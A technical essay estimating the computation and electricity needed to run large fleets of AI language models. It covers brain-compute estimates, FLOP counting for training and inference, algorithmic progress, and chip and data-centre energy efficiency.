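| Known algorithms | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
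| Known algorithms | Image classification in the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limits | 20 W at body temperature | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | A 2017 graphics chip with at least the brain's bandwidth | At most 10^14 |
| Communication | The ratio of communication to computation in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are estimates of how much would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower.

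He also gives probabilities for the narrower question of how much computation it would take to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its biological counterpart. He puts 15 per cent on less than 10^13 FLOP/s, 30 per cent on 10^13 to 10^15, 30 per cent on 10^15 to 10^17, 20 per cent on 10^17 to 10^21, and 5 per cent on anything higher. The 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s figure underlying the Erasi equation falls in that last range.

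These probabilities are one person's judgement about unsettled science. Carlsmith says the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample, and that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. He also assumes a computer with enough memory and fast enough connections to keep every processor busy. Processors in real computers are idle some of the time, so an energy estimate that uses his FLOP/s figures must also use a sustained efficiency that accounts for this.

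### A much higher estimate, and what it implied for energy

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The paper was an entry in a contest about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

*Estimating the energy requirements of advanced AI from first principles* starts from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and adds five orders of magnitude. Three account for the complexity of neurons, because in one experiment a network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters to predict the behaviour of a single cortical neuron. The other two account for timing. A neuron fires about once a second but could fire about 100 times a second, and the paper argues that it also has to compute each time it could fire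 but doesn't.

Carlsmith had considered both points. He gives the experiment little weight because the network had to predict the neuron's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, and a smaller network might be enough for the brain's actual tasks. His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s already includes between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions, so the upper part of the range already covers the timing that the extra factor of 100 is meant to add. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also describe his methods as converging on 10^15 to 10^21, which makes their figure look closer to his than it is.

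The paper allows for an AI needing either less or more computation than a brain. It could need less because a call-centre worker's brain also handles vision, smell and athletic reflexes, which an AI doing the same job wouldn't need. It could need more because early machines tend to be wasteful. The paper therefore assigns probabilities to ten ranges, from 1/100,000 of a brain or less (up to 10^16 FLOP/s) to 100,000 brains or more (10^25 FLOP/s and above). Each range gets 10 per cent. The paper first calls this distribution log-normal, but its later term, "log uniform", is correct, because every factor of ten has the same probability, whereas a log-normal distribution peaks in the middle on a log scale. The flat distribution puts much more weight on extreme values than a log-normal with the same middle would.

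The energy calculation uses the high end of their brain estimate and the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. They double the chip's 700 W to allow for other electronics, double it again for cooling, and halve it because chips don't always run at full load, which gives 1.4 kW per chip. If each chip does 10^15 useful FLOP/s, an AGI that needs 10^21 FLOP/s requires a million chips and draws about 1 GW. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $100,000 an hour, while their target for the total cost of an AGI is $25 an hour. A hundred million such systems would draw 10^17 W, about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

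Using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s with the same chip gives 1.4 kW per AGI, which costs about 10 cents an hour. A hundred million of them would draw 140 GW, roughly a ninth of American generating capacity. Changing only the estimate of the brain's computation changes the answer by a factor of a million.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are almost certain that if cheap AGI arrives by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computation than their figure for the brain, so they don't forecast a world that uses 10^17 W. They combine the flat distribution with a forecast that computing will probably become 10 to 100 times cheaper, and get a 16 per cent chance of running an AGI for less than $25 an hour.

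Nearly all of that 16 per cent comes from the two lowest rows, in which an AGI needs about 10^17 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith gives a 75 per cent probability that 10^17 or less is enough for his neuron-by-neuron model. If we replace their flat probabilities with his and keep their hardware forecast, the 16 per cent becomes about two thirds. The substitution is generous, since he asks what would be enough with the right software and they ask what the first systems people build will need. But it means that their pessimism about cost comes mostly from the brain figure rather than from their views on chips.

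### Counting a language model's operations

We can count a language model's operations from its design, without any neuroscience. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers of weights. For each weight, it does one multiplication and adds the product to a running total, so a model with N active parameters does about 2N FLOP per token. The other operations add little computation unless the text is very long.

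Training a model takes three times as much computation per token as running it. The model first predicts the next token, which takes 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. The training algorithm then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it calculates how to change the weights and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is 6N FLOP per token, or about 6ND FLOP for training on D tokens.

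For the running example, with 10^12 active parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the sums are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 FLOP |
| One copy | 2 × 10^12 FLOP × 100 tokens a second | 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| A million copies | 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 10^6 | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Training | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13 tokens) | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

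One copy does a fifth of Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, well within his range. At that figure, the whole fleet does as much computation as 200,000 brains. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure, the same fleet, which writes 75 million words a second, does only as much computation as a fifth of a brain to two brains.

Language models are a new case for Carlsmith's method of scaling up from known algorithms. A model with 10^11 active parameters, writing at 100 tokens a second, does 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Models of about that size can write working software, so that job doesn't require 10^20 FLOP/s. We still don't know what share of human ability writing software represents, and Carlsmith had the same difficulty with image classifiers.

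Training computation grows faster than inference computation as models get larger. If a model with N parameters is trained on D = rN tokens, where r is fixed, training takes 6rN² FLOP and inference takes 2N FLOP per token. A model ten times larger therefore needs a hundred times as much computation to train and ten times as much per token to run.

Inference has used as much computation as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, because processing T tokens takes 2NT operations and training on D tokens takes 6ND. The running example reaches that point after 6 × 10^13 tokens, which its million copies write in about a week.

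### How many training tokens per parameter?

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter dates from 2022, when DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's researchers had studied how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training computation, and found that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

The best number of training tokens per parameter also depends on the cost of running the model after training. A company with many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer, because it pays for the extra training once and saves on every token the model processes afterwards. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the numbers, but figures for open models show how far the ratio has risen. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) on about 39 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3,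 released at the end of that year, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter. By the same measure, Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) had about 480, and the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) had about 1,600.

Part of the increase comes from counting only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per stored parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio. But the 6ND rule uses active parameters, so 400 is the right ratio for calculating computation.

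At 400 tokens per parameter, training the running example would take 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times the earlier figure. The fleet would need nearly five months of use, instead of a week, to match that computation. Training would also require 4 × 10^14 tokens of text, 27 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, so the developers of the new system would probably have to generate much of the text or reuse the same text several times.

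The rule can also be used to estimate a model's size from its training compute. Ostrovsky's figure of about 10^26 FLOP for a recent frontier training run is enough to train a model with about 9 × 10^11 active parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 at 400. The second estimate is much closer to the 10^11 that people usually assume for today's best models.

The 6ND formula leaves out some of the computation in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Writing each token takes 2N operations before any learning starts, and developers throw away some of what the model writes.

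### Experts, long contexts and reasoning

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token, which takes about 7 × 10^10 FLOP. Using all its stored parameters would take 18 times as many. If the running example had the same ratio of stored to active parameters, it would store 1.8 × 10^13 parameters. Holding them all in memory would take more chips but wouldn't change the number of operations per token.

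Long texts increase the computation needed per token. To write a new token, a model compares it with every earlier token in its context, which is all the text it is currently working from. A standard design with L layers that each handle lists of d numbers has N ≈ 12Ld² weights, and comparing a token with n earlier ones takes about 4Lnd FLOP. The comparisons therefore add a fraction of about n/(6d) to the basic 2N FLOP per token.

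An ordinary model with 10^12 parameters might have 128 layers and a d of 25,600. The comparisons would double the computation per token when the context reached about 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a fairly long novel. At a million tokens, the computation per token would be 7.5 times the basic figure. These figures are close to the worst case, because many newer designs compare each token with only some of the earlier text, or with a compressed version of it.

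Processing each token a model reads also takes 2N FLOP, but the running example counts only the tokens that the copies write. Operators can store the results for text that a model has already read, so only new text adds computation. If each copy read ten new tokens for every one it wrote, the fleet would do eleven times as much computation as the table shows. The figure of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s is therefore a minimum for a fleet that does real work.

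Reasoning models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, which increases the number of tokens per answer but not the computation per token. A 500-token answer from the running example takes 10^15 FLOP. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, it takes 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP and arrives after 105 seconds instead of 5. The fleet's power stays the same, because every copy was already generating 100 tokens a second, but the fleet answers only 1/21 as many questions. An estimate based on questions per day has to include the reasoning tokens, or it will be far too low.

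### The same ability takes less computation each year

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although better training data contribute too. Most estimates give the factor by which the training computation needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, quotes factors from 3 to 60.

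The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the training data and model size fixed, so only improvements in method count. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trains small models with and without particular inventions and extrapolates to large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale of capability and fits a statistical model to the results. As a check, it looks for models that reached a given level with less computation than any earlier model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* relies entirely on such record-setting models, however they reached their scores. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers inference instead of training and tracks the price of running a model that gets a given test score. That price fell by a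 factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between companies. Anson Ho reviews most of the evidence on training in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and adds his own guess.

| Source | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training computation, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training computation, for models trained with about 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 |
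| *The Price of Progress* | Inference cost, without the effects of cheaper chips and competition | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training computation for a level of capability | 6 (range 2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training computation | 10 (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least training computation for a test score | 60 |

The high figures rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, this implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year. MIRI's figure of 60 is an average that depends on how the levels of ability are weighted. The median in the same analysis is 16, according to Epoch AI, and the analysis gives an overall guess of 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.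 A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found rates of 16 to 26 reasonable for test scores, but thought they overstated progress in general. They also thought 3 was too low, because studies of initial training leave out later training and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

Distillation makes training computation hard to count, because the smaller model learns from a larger teacher that had to be trained first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with about 3 per cent of the training computation. Most estimates leave out the teacher's training, so they show how little computation a company needs to catch up with an existing model and understate what it would need without one.

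Estimates from statistical models can rest on false assumptions. Ho's earlier work, for example, assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. He accepts a criticism that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than his figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that nearly agree, with the computation required halving every six to eight months. One is for training computation, one is a guess by Amodei, and the third is the inference figure from *The Price of Progress*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

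The source of the gains is also disputed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, it should be a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs aren't very different. He thinks better data explain much of the gains.

Another explanation is that some inventions save more computation in larger models. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than the design it replaced in training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending this trend to 10^23 FLOP and including later inventions gives a total saving of more than 20,000 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio. If this is right, much of the apparent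 progress happened because companies increased their training computation about fourfold every year, which increased the savings from two existing inventions. Progress would then slow if training runs stopped growing. But the largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP, so this conclusion relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

The training figures are the wrong ones to use for estimating the power needed to run a system. Training computation grows with the square of model size, so if a smaller model can do the same work with a tenth of the training computation, it is only about 3.2 times smaller and needs about 3.2 times less computation for inference. That is close to the factor of 3 in *The Price of Progress*, though the match could be a coincidence. Some inventions move computation from training to inference. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, by writing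 many more tokens, got test scores that would otherwise have taken about ten times more training computation.

The running example specifies a model rather than an ability, so its 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s will stay the same while the work the fleet can do improves. If we instead held the work fixed and the computation needed for inference fell threefold every year, the work would take about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s after three years. Anyone estimating the energy needed for a given ability should therefore state which year's methods they assume.

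### How many copies, and how fast?

A million copies at 100 tokens a second do the same amount of computation as ten million copies at 10 tokens a second. Which is more useful depends on the work. One copy running at thirty times the speed of speech could do a year of step-by-step reasoning in about twelve days. Thirty copies at the speed of speech could match that only if the problem split into thirty parts. Slow copies are fine for answering thousands of separate customers.

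The best way to choose the number of copies is to multiply the number of tasks per day by the tokens each one takes, then divide by the number of tokens one copy can write in a day. A copy at 100 tokens a second writes 8.64 million tokens a day. Ten million tasks a day at a million tokens each would therefore require about 1.2 million copies running all day, slightly more than the running example has. Demand rises and falls during the day, so a service that must never keep anyone waiting needs spare copies for the busiest hour.

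A system that matches one expert is very different from one that matches humanity, even if both run the same model. The table uses talking speed, about 3.3 tokens a second, as a crude measure of how fast a person works. It also uses a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter.

| System | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Time until running it has used as much computation as training it |
|---|---|---|---|
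| One expert | 3.3 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 570,000 years |
| One copy of the running example | 100 | 2 × 10^14 | 19,000 years |
| A million copies | 10^8 | 2 × 10^20 | 7 days |
| Eight billion people | 2.7 × 10^10 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 38 minutes |

With a brain-equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, the figures for one expert and for eight billion people would both be 150 times higher.

For a system that matches one expert, almost all of the computation is training, which its developers must do in full even if they only ever run one copy. For a system that matches everyone alive, training is a negligible share of the total. Leaving out training would therefore make an estimate far too low for the first system but barely change it for the second.

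Few plans would need eight billion copies. A society needs many people just to cover every field, because people have to specialise, but each copy of a model has all of the model's knowledge. A single copy could answer a question about tax law and then one about bridge design. The number of copies needed depends on how much work has to happen at once, and the system in the running example already produces as many words as 30 million people talking nonstop.

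## How many joules does each operation cost?

The running example does 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. To convert that to watts, we divide by sustained efficiency, the useful FLOP obtained from each joule drawn from the grid. Manufacturers don't publish this figure, but they do publish a top speed and a power rating for each chip. Dividing the speed by the power gives an efficiency about five times higher than a data centre gets in practice.

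### From the chip to the grid

NVIDIA's B200, the successor to the H100, has a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and a maximum power of 1,000 W, according to Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's servers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.25 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

The "16 bits" is the numerical precision, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry and energy. The B200's peak doubles to 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits and doubles again to 9 × 10^15 at 4 bits, with the same power rating. Companies often run finished models at 8 bits or fewer, so the running example, which uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout, errs toward overestimating energy use.

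Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for engineers to restart a job after a failure. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work for the model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40 per cent, a conventional figure for training, when it estimates the size of the computers needed for the biggest training runs. Utilisation during inference can be far lower.

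The server around the chip also uses power. According to NVIDIA, a DGX B200 server with eight of these chips draws at most about 14.3 kW, or 1.79 kW per chip. The extra 0.79 kW goes to ordinary processors, network cards, fans and losses in the power supply.

The last step is to account for the power the building uses beyond its computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by the power its computing equipment draws. Google reports a yearly average of about 1.1 for its data centres.

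| Step | Input | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed over the chip's rated power | 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 1,000 W | 2.25 × 10^12 |
| Utilisation | 40 per cent | 9.0 × 10^11 |
| The chip's share of the server | 1,790 W instead of 1,000 W | 5.0 × 10^11 |
| The building | PUE of 1.1 | 4.6 × 10^11 |

Epoch AI does a similar calculation for the GB200, a version of the B200 that runs at 1,200 W. It multiplies the chip's power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other equipment outside the servers, and by 1.4 for the building, for a combined factor of 2.44. By this estimate, the AI chips use about 40 per cent of the electricity. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50 to 60 per cent for the largest data centres, and the steps in the table give 51 per cent.

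Much of that disagreement is about the building's energy overhead. Epoch AI's 1.4 is a peak PUE, the ratio when the data centre is at full capacity. Planning a grid connection requires the peak figure, but estimating annual electricity use requires the average.

Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, lists the GB200's peak as 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40 per cent utilisation, Epoch AI's factors give 3.4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Leaving out the network switches and using a PUE of 1.1 gives 5.0 × 10^11. The running example uses 4.5 × 10^11, which is between the two.

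### The newest chips

The B200's successor is Rubin, which NVIDIA is now producing in volume. NVIDIA lists 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 35 × 10^15 at 4 bits. It also says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of the chips, which is 2.5 kW per chip, including its share of the data centre's other power use. At 16 bits, that gives a peak of 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule of grid electricity. At 40 per cent utilisation, the sustained efficiency is 6.4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, about 40 per cent better than the B200's.

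The Rubin chip itself is no more efficient than the B200 at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power at roughly 1.8 kW, which gives the same 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The gain comes from a lower assumed overhead, which is 39 per cent of the chip's power for Rubin, compared with 97 per cent in the B200 calculation. That is a big drop for one generation, so NVIDIA may be assuming that the chips in a full data centre run below their maximum power.

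At 8 bits, Rubin's peak is 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule of grid electricity, about three times the B200's. Most of the new generation's improvement is in low-precision arithmetic, so a model that needs 16 bits gains little.

NVIDIA also projects "up to 10x more tokens per megawatt" than the GB200 when running Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. This is a manufacturer's projection for a case that suits its product, but a tenfold gain is much larger than any improvement in FLOP per joule between the two chips. If the projection is even roughly right, something other than arithmetic must use much of the GB200's energy when it runs this model.

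### Moving data costs energy too

A formula that counts only FLOP leaves out the energy of moving numbers around. A fuller version adds up every kind of event on the chip:

energy = sum of (number of events × energy per event) + static power × time

An event is one operation or the transfer of one byte (eight bits). Static power is the power the chip draws even when idle.

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy per event for NVIDIA's A100, the chip before the H100, in picojoules (1 pJ = 10^-12 joules). Most of the values come from published measurements.

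| Event on an A100 | Energy | Equivalent in matrix FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP in the matrix units | 0.70 pJ | 1 |
| One FLOP in the general-purpose (vector) units | 13.0 pJ | 19 |
| One byte from the small memory inside each core | 12.7 pJ | 18 |
| One byte from the cache that all cores share | 37.7 pJ | 54 |
| One byte sent to another chip | 64 pJ | 91 |
| One byte from main memory | 104.9 pJ | 150 |

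This is mostly due to distance. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, and the energy grows with the wire's length. Transistors have become much smaller, but a centimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it did in 2007.

Suppose the system in the running example stores each of its 10^12 active weights in one byte and converts them to 16 bits for the arithmetic. It has to read all the weights to produce a token, which takes 105 J at the A100 figures. The arithmetic uses only 1.4 J, for 2 × 10^12 FLOP at 0.70 pJ each. If the chips served one request at a time, the fleet would need more than 10 GW for reading weights and arithmetic alone.

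Operators reduce the energy per token of reading weights from memory by processing many requests together, so that each weight is read once and used for all of them. With 64 requests sharing each read, memory takes 1.6 J per token, slightly more than the arithmetic.

| Requests sharing each read | Memory, J per token | Arithmetic, J per token | Total, J per token | Fleet, chips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
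| 1 | 105 | 1.4 | 106 | 10.6 GW |
| 8 | 13.1 | 1.4 | 14.5 | 1.5 GW |
| 64 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 300 MW |
| 512 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 160 MW |

The number of FLOP per token is the same in every row, but the energy varies by a factor of 66.

*Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI processors, gives a general formula for this. Ignoring static power,

FLOP per joule = 1 ÷ (energy per FLOP + energy per byte ÷ I)

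where I is the number of FLOP the chip does for each byte it moves. When I is very large, efficiency approaches its maximum, which is one divided by the energy per FLOP. Efficiency is half the maximum when I equals the energy per byte divided by the energy per FLOP, because data and arithmetic then cost the same. For the A100 that happens at 150 FLOP per byte. A one-byte weight takes part in two FLOP for each request, so 75 requests have to share each read.

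The number of requests sharing each read of the weights also limits utilisation. A B200 can read 7.7 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory. With 64 requests sharing one-byte weights, each byte read is used for 128 FLOP, so the chip can do at most 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 44 per cent of its peak. Inference can therefore reach the 40 per cent assumed for the running example only if about 60 or more requests share each read.

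Batching requests is harder in a mixture-of-experts model, because different requests use different experts. If the system stored 18 times as many weights as it used for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, it would have to process over a thousand requests together for each expert to serve 64 of them. A service with a million busy copies would have enough requests to do this, but one with a few dozen users wouldn't.

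The model keeps a record of earlier text for each conversation, and requests usually can't share it. The example design from the last section has 128 layers and lists of 25,600 numbers, so it would store about 6.6 million numbers for every token in its context. At one byte per number and 10,000 tokens of context, it would read 66 GB for each new token. This takes 6.9 J on an A100, more energy than the weights and the arithmetic require together. Newer designs shrink the record by a factor of ten or more, which brings the energy below 0.7 J.

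Some of the arithmetic is also wasted. The matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, and when there are too few requests to fill a block, the chip fills the rest with zeros and multiplies those too. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running a small model for a few users did up to 64 times as many matrix operations as it needed, and that the padding accounted for up to about a fifth of the energy used above static power. They also found that A100 runs of nearly the same length differed by up to 6.6 times in energy, so an energy estimate that multiplies running time by an average power can be badly wrong.

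We can check the figure of 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule with the additive form. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* gives 0.52 pJ per FLOP and 11.68 pJ per bit of memory traffic for the H100. With 64 requests sharing each read, a token takes 1.0 J for arithmetic and 1.5 J for memory, or 2.5 J in all. Applying the overheads from the B200 calculation gives 4.9 J at the grid, close to the 4.4 J from dividing 2 × 10^12 FLOP by 4.5 × 10^11. The agreement is partly luck, because the sum leaves out static power and the record of earlier text, and the B200 is a newer chip than the H100.

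### Common errors

The most common mistake is to use the largest speed on a data sheet. NVIDIA gives many of its speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which half the weights are zero in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. Most models don't have that pattern, so the "dense" figure, usually half as large, is the right one. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 36 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits for eight B200s, or 4.5 × 10^15 each, which is twice the dense speed. Rubin's advertised 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s is a sparse figure at 4 bits, 12.5 times its dense speed at 16 bits. Using it in the running example would give an answer more than ten times too low.

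Sharma's table of efficiencies uses sparse figures and labels them as such. But its B200 entries for 8 and 4 bits (2 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule) are about twice the sparse figures in the specifications. This makes the B200 look more efficient than Rubin at 4 bits, which Sharma attributes to Rubin's higher power. With the correct 4-bit figure for the B200, 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, Rubin is more efficient.

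Sharma also counts the cooling overhead twice. Sharma adopts 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic efficiency and says that this already allows for cooling, but then divides the electricity used by data centres by a PUE of 1.3 before applying it. This understates the available computing by about a quarter. The efficiency is also optimistic for 16-bit work. The training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would use 83 gigawatt-hours at Sharma's efficiency, but 185 at 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.

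Other estimates leave out overheads. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calculates that 1 per cent of the world's electricity could support about 10^23 FLOP/s, allowing 700 W per chip. It acknowledges that this ignores cooling and similar overheads, but the figure also assumes peak speeds. At 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the same electricity would support 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, less than a sixth as much.

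The opposite error is to assume that a chip always draws its rated power. By the H100 energy figures above, a chip at 40 per cent utilisation uses about 200 W for arithmetic and another 310 W to read from memory at full speed. The total is 510 W plus static power, compared with a rating of 700 W. The rating is a fair approximation for a busy chip but much too high for one that is idle for most of the day. Epoch AI took the combined rated power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, multiplied it by 2.5, and got about 30 GW. That is the supply needed to run every chip at full power, and actual consumption would be lower.

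It's also easy to use the wrong number of FLOP. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* counts six FLOP per parameter for each token in inference, but that is the figure for training, and the usual count for inference is two. Its totals may still be reasonable because it fits its memory term to measured energy, but it will overstate arithmetic's share of that energy.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an operation took about 100 J in the 1940s and takes picojoules today. This improvement in efficiency, known as Koomey's law, slowed around 2000. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that FLOP per joule doubled every 1.5 years before then and every 2.7 years since.

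AI chips have improved slightly faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time at two years, and its *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40 per cent a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the peak speed of whole systems per watt of peak power grew by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, because PUE was already close to its ideal value of 1 and improved by less than 5 per cent a year. These figures are based on rated performance rather than measurements of useful work, and the supercomputer data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers.

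The rate depends heavily on what people hold fixed. The two single-chip rows below use the specifications already given, taking Rubin's power as 1.8 kW.

| Measure | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips at 32 bits (Ho and colleagues) | About 15 years to 2023 | 1.29 times |
| Leading AI supercomputers at 16 bits (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 2019–2025 | 1.34 times |
| Leading AI chips (Epoch AI) | To 2024 | 1.4 times |
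| H100 to Rubin at 16 bits, chip only | 2022–2026 | 1.12 times |
| H100 to Rubin at 8 bits, chip only | 2022–2026 | 1.36 times |

At a fixed 16 bits, energy efficiency has improved slowly since 2022, and all of the improvement came with the B200. The earlier rate of 35 to 40 per cent has continued only for buyers who can switch to numbers with fewer bits. They can make that switch a few more times at most, because a number needs at least one bit.

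*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) likewise argues that better transistors no longer account for most of the efficiency gains, and that more now has to come from lower precision, better use of memory and better software. It recommends keeping the definition of a FLOP fixed and counting all of these as efficiency. This is good advice for estimating energy requirements, because lowering the FLOP count and raising the efficiency for the same software improvement would count the saving twice.

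Measurements of finished work show faster progress. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested small models on chips for personal computers and found that, over 16 months, newer chips gave 5.9 times as much accuracy per joule but only 1.7 times as much per watt. Most of the gain per joule came from finishing sooner. The per-joule figure is the relevant one for estimating energy. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar pattern in data centres, where the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The index of capacity to run agents also counts memory and the links between chips.

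If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 a year, the running example's power falls from 440 MW to about 100 MW in five years. It falls only to about 250 MW if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.12 a year, the rate NVIDIA has achieved at 16 bits.

### How much better can conventional chips get?

Nearly all processors are CMOS chips, which compute by switching transistors on and off and throw away the stored charge each time. Ho and colleagues estimate the most FLOP per joule that such chips could ever reach. They add two costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

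energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The estimate of the energy per switch starts from the Landauer limit and adds one or two orders of magnitude so that the transistor works reliably. This gives 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules.

The number of switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch during one multiplication. Real chips also need transistors for control. The H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors as its multipliers seem to require, so the upper end of the range is 3,000 switches.

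Ho and colleagues allow for wires with capacitance up to ten times lower than today's, lengths of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 V, compared with about 0.7 V now. They also consider current leaking through idle transistors, but find it small enough to ignore.

They then drew random values from all these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits. The energy needed for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times the H100's peak efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement within that range is about 40 to 1,000 times.

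The arithmetic for the wires seems to contain a mistake. The printed range, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, comes from using the voltage in the formula instead of its square. Squaring the voltage gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19, with a middle value four times higher. If the simulation has the same mistake, the final limit is too low by perhaps a factor of two, which is well within the stated uncertainty.

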